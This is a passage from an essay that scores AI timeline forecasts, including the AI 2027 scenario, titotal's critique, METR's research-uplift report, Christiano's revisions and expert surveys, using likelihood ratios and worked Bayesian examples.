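The result is stronger evidence against both men's forecasts than for either one. A forecaster who had given an AI gold medal a 50 per cent chance would have beaten Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1 and Christiano by about 6 to 1. Although the two disagreed about the shape of progress, both underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

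### A curve that had to reach infinity

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* included far more numbers, so critics could examine how those numbers led to the conclusion. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticized the scenario's model of when AI would automate coding. One of the main objections was to the assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

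Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The table compares steady doublings with doublings that each take 10 per cent less time than the one before:

| Doublings needed | Months if each takes the same time | Months if each is 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | 100 | 44 |
| Any number | No limit | Under 50 |

Going from ten doublings to twenty makes the required task about a thousand times longer. This adds more than four years to the forecast in the first column but only 11 months in the second. Once a modeller assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecast date hardly depends on how capable AI is today or how difficult full automation turns out to be.

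*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defends the curve by arguing that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the trend must rise to infinity. This a priori argument shows at most that the doubling time gets shorter at some stage. It is equally compatible with ten more years of steady doublings followed by a sudden rise, so it can't justify a forecast for 2027.

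In AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland defended using the model on the grounds that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive. Someone considering law school, for example, pays a high cost now for benefits spread over a career, so they have to guess, at least implicitly, how long that career will last. A model makes the guess explicit. This is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't answer the complaint that this model's output mostly reflected the assumption its builders had put in.

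The group's next model, released in December 2025, still used a faster-than-exponential trend but let users choose a different one. It forecast the automation of coding in about 2032, whereas the earlier model's forecast was 2027 or 2028. Most of the difference came from modeling more carefully how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Modeling changes of this sort shifted the forecasters' views more than any new evidence had. Lifland had never fully believed the earlier model. When its forecast was December 2028, his own was 2030, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. He added about a year and a half to the new model's forecast for similar reasons.

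According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, timelines shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, lengthened during 2025, and shortened abruptly in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. AI capabilities improved much more steadily than the forecasts changed.

### Behind schedule and ahead of it

The AI Futures Project also graded *AI 2027* against events. A scenario is harder to score than a probability because its authors may think a different outcome is more likely. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but faster than the authors' medians by the time they published it. They therefore expected slower progress than the scenario describes.

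*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. It calculated that if that pace continued, with an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, takeoff would run from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the figure for pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Three months later they concluded that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

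These figures must be in the same units to be compared. The group took METR's findings to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, 19 months after *AI 2027* appeared. If the scenario reached that level five months later, it allowed 24 months, so on this measure events have moved at about 126 per cent of the scenario's pace (24/19).

Part of the jump from 65 to 126 per cent comes from a change in what the forecasters measured. The first grade averaged measures including benchmark scores, data centre construction and company revenue. Revenue was at about 80 per cent of the predicted level and has since exceeded it. The estimated effect of AI on research looked worst in the first grading, at only 17 per cent, but now looks best.

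Some of that reversal reflects better information. The early estimate relied on outsiders' guesses, while METR had seen records from inside Anthropic. When the early estimate was made, the effect may already have been larger than outsiders could tell.

Scoring results as a percentage of the predicted level also exaggerates the error when the quantity is growing quickly from almost nothing. If AI's contribution to the pace of research doubles every four months, a contribution at 17 per cent of the predicted level is about ten months behind the forecast, which is a small error for a prediction of this kind.

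On other measures, reality is still far behind *AI 2027*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. Naam acknowledges that the forecasters had said in advance that real work might lag well behind benchmarks. *AI 2027* can still be roughly right about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, because help with many short tasks can produce a large acceleration even if AI can't work alone for long. If both measurements are right, the scenario was partly wrong about what would produce that acceleration.

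### An outcome with a probability below 4 per cent

The group's views had seemed settled, as its forecasts of August 2026 show. Lifland and colleagues now had three ways to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. They could extrapolate METR's time horizons, company revenue, or coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers.

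In Kokotajlo's simple calculation from uplift, AI was making engineers twice as fast, an extra speed of 1, and an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, an extra speed of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra speed was doubling every two months. He used five months instead, partly because one recent model had been unusually good for its date and partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

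All three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. But the methods supplied only one input, the amount of progress needed for an Automated Coder, to the same model of how automation speeds up research, so their agreement could not reveal an error in that model.

METR's report appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by that month. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the analysis might contain mistakes.

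The model produces its forecasts by running many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast later, because in most simulations that reach 1.7 by November, acceleration grows faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

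They checked this against simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Simulations that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous median was around 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

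The three simpler methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so they may predict progress that is too slow. But all four methods start from data about Anthropic over roughly the same year, so an unusual year there would distort all of them. This is much the same weakness as in August.

The dates are also very sensitive to METR's estimate. If AI's extra contribution to the pace of progress rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI would make progress five times as fast by around July 2027. But if AI made progress only 1.3 times as fast in November, as Toby Ord's reading of the benchmark scores implies, its contribution was 0.3 and doubled about every ten months. Progress would then become five times as fast around January 2030.

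### Which part of the forecast to change

A forecaster whose model gave the observed result a probability under 4 per cent can explain the discrepancy in three ways. The model may be sound but have the wrong parameter values. It may leave out something important, so that no parameter values would make it accurate. Or the measurement may be wrong.

Throwing away the simulations that don't match assumes that the model's structure is right and the measurement is exact. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone trusts the model completely and gives a 4 per cent chance that the true acceleration is at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report a figure that high half the time if the true acceleration were at least 1.7, and one time in ten if it were lower. After METR reports such a figure, that person should raise the chance to only 17 per cent, because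 their confidence in the model gives them reason to doubt the measurement.

Now suppose the person had initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the model had the wrong structure, and that a better model would have given a 40 per cent chance of so large an acceleration. The same report then raises the chance that the acceleration is real to about 46 per cent, and the chance that the structure is wrong to 49 per cent. The person should take both possibilities more seriously, but still have considerable doubt about the measurement.

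Lifland and colleagues considered possible explanations for the model's failure, including different parameters and changes to its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. This makes the February 2027 date from their filtered simulations hard to rely on. If the failure came from the model's structure, the simulations that happened to match November's figure may have done so for the wrong reason, and there is no reason to trust their results after November.

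Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is an older example of one that failed because of its parameters. She used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, then estimated when that much would be available. Her median was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her disputed premises have held up well, above all that progress would come from computing power, yet the date now looks about twenty years too late. Davidson's 2023 model changed the structure by adding AI's contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When people later put newer figures for the growth of computing power and algorithms into his model, its medians fell to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting the inputs therefore moved the forecast at least as much as adding AI's contribution to research.

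Cotra's forecast was easy to diagnose because others could measure the growth rates separately from the arrival of human-level AI. The AI Futures Model is harder to diagnose because several of its important quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves, have no direct measurement, and many combinations of values for these quantities could produce an acceleration of 1.7.

Changing only a parameter would be reasonable if some plausible value fitted earlier progress and the acceleration in both May and November. If the values that fit November imply things about earlier years that didn't happen, the structure needs to change. If independent measurements, such as OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, keep showing much slower improvement, doubts about METR's estimate should grow.

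A forecaster can always adjust a model to fit the past, so the useful test of a revised model is what it predicts next. The filtered simulations can be tested sooner than most arguments about takeoff, because their median date is only months away. If AI is still speeding up research by about 1.7 times in the spring of 2027, most of the simulations will have been wrong.

### Christiano and the sceptics

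Christiano also revised his forecast in the autumn of 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that over the previous two months he had raised his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, based on what he called low-confidence data, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The change was modest, although he described recent events as extremely alarming. It implies that the new evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the Olympiad result.

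He had other evidence in mind besides METR's report. On a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI systems had gone from doing under 2 per cent acceptably to around 40 per cent in a year. He also thought AI had contributed more to mathematics in October than in the previous decade. In remarks reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, which resembles mathematics in many ways but is messier and needs more computing power for experiments. Progress in mathematics is suggestive but can't settle the matter, because the differences he mentions are decisive in the growth models.

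In an interview the same month, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued on its current path. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious error was expecting slower progress. Thezvi adds that, apart from the dates, the future Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

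Christiano has mostly revised his timelines, and his 2018 argument for a gradual takeoff could still be right. World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so his original test is unresolved. Because output lags behind capability, superintelligence could arrive before the test is settled. But a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year leaves little time for the weaker systems he expected to transform the economy first.

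Ramez Naam had reached a very different conclusion in September in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimating that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. METR's report doesn't refute him, because AI can speed up research considerably even if the feedback loop would fade without more chips and staff. But the report makes his position harder to defend if the loop has strengthened as quickly as the AI Futures Project believes.

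Others thought the reaction to METR had gone too far. Thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less than 50 per cent likely, and thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier. METR had largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already claiming, so the forecasters with good reason to revise in November were mainly those who had dismissed the claims as marketing. But the finding was clearly not obvious to everyone who follows the subject closely. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

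### If 2027 passes quietly

Predictions about the near future can soon be checked, and likelihood ratios measure how strongly the result favours one forecaster over another. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 5 per cent. If none arrives by then, the result favours the sceptic by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. If one does arrive, it favours the first forecaster by 0.60 to 0.05, or 12 to 1. People should trust the first forecaster less if none arrives, but the result would not discredit that forecaster, who had openly given it a 40 per cent chance.

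Thezvi's *AI #194* makes a similar point using the 2016 American election. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton about a 71 per cent chance when some others gave her 99. Had she won, the result would have favoured the others by only 1.4 to 1. This defence applies to forecasters who publish probabilities, but not to those who say that an intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027", as the title of the AI Futures Project's November post does, even if the post itself is more careful.

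Companies have made predictions that are harder to score. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate milestones would have been better. It tries to restate the prediction in a form that events could prove false, then argues that it is unlikely to come true. With milestones, outsiders could have checked well before 2027 whether Anthropic's expectations were on course, instead of waiting for the deadline and then disputing what "powerful" meant.

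### Survey answers that hardly moved

Larger panels of experts have changed their minds much less about an intelligence explosion than about when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the median chance researchers gave that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of human-level AI was 10 per cent in both 2016 and 2022.

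The surveys also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, roughly half of the researchers thought this argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

The experts may have considered the evidence and still given stable answers, because the questions are conditional. Better language models could reasonably change someone's view of when AI will take over research without changing their view of what would happen afterward. Until recently there were also hardly any data on partly automated research, so most people had to answer from general principles, which had not changed since 2016.

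But stable answers can still be poorly founded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave very different dates for the same milestones depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. If a change of wording can move answers that much, many respondents had probably not thought about the subject in detail. They also answered before AI was doing a substantial share of AI research. A new survey could put the same conditional question to researchers who have since worked with such systems and to researchers who have not, and compare their answers.
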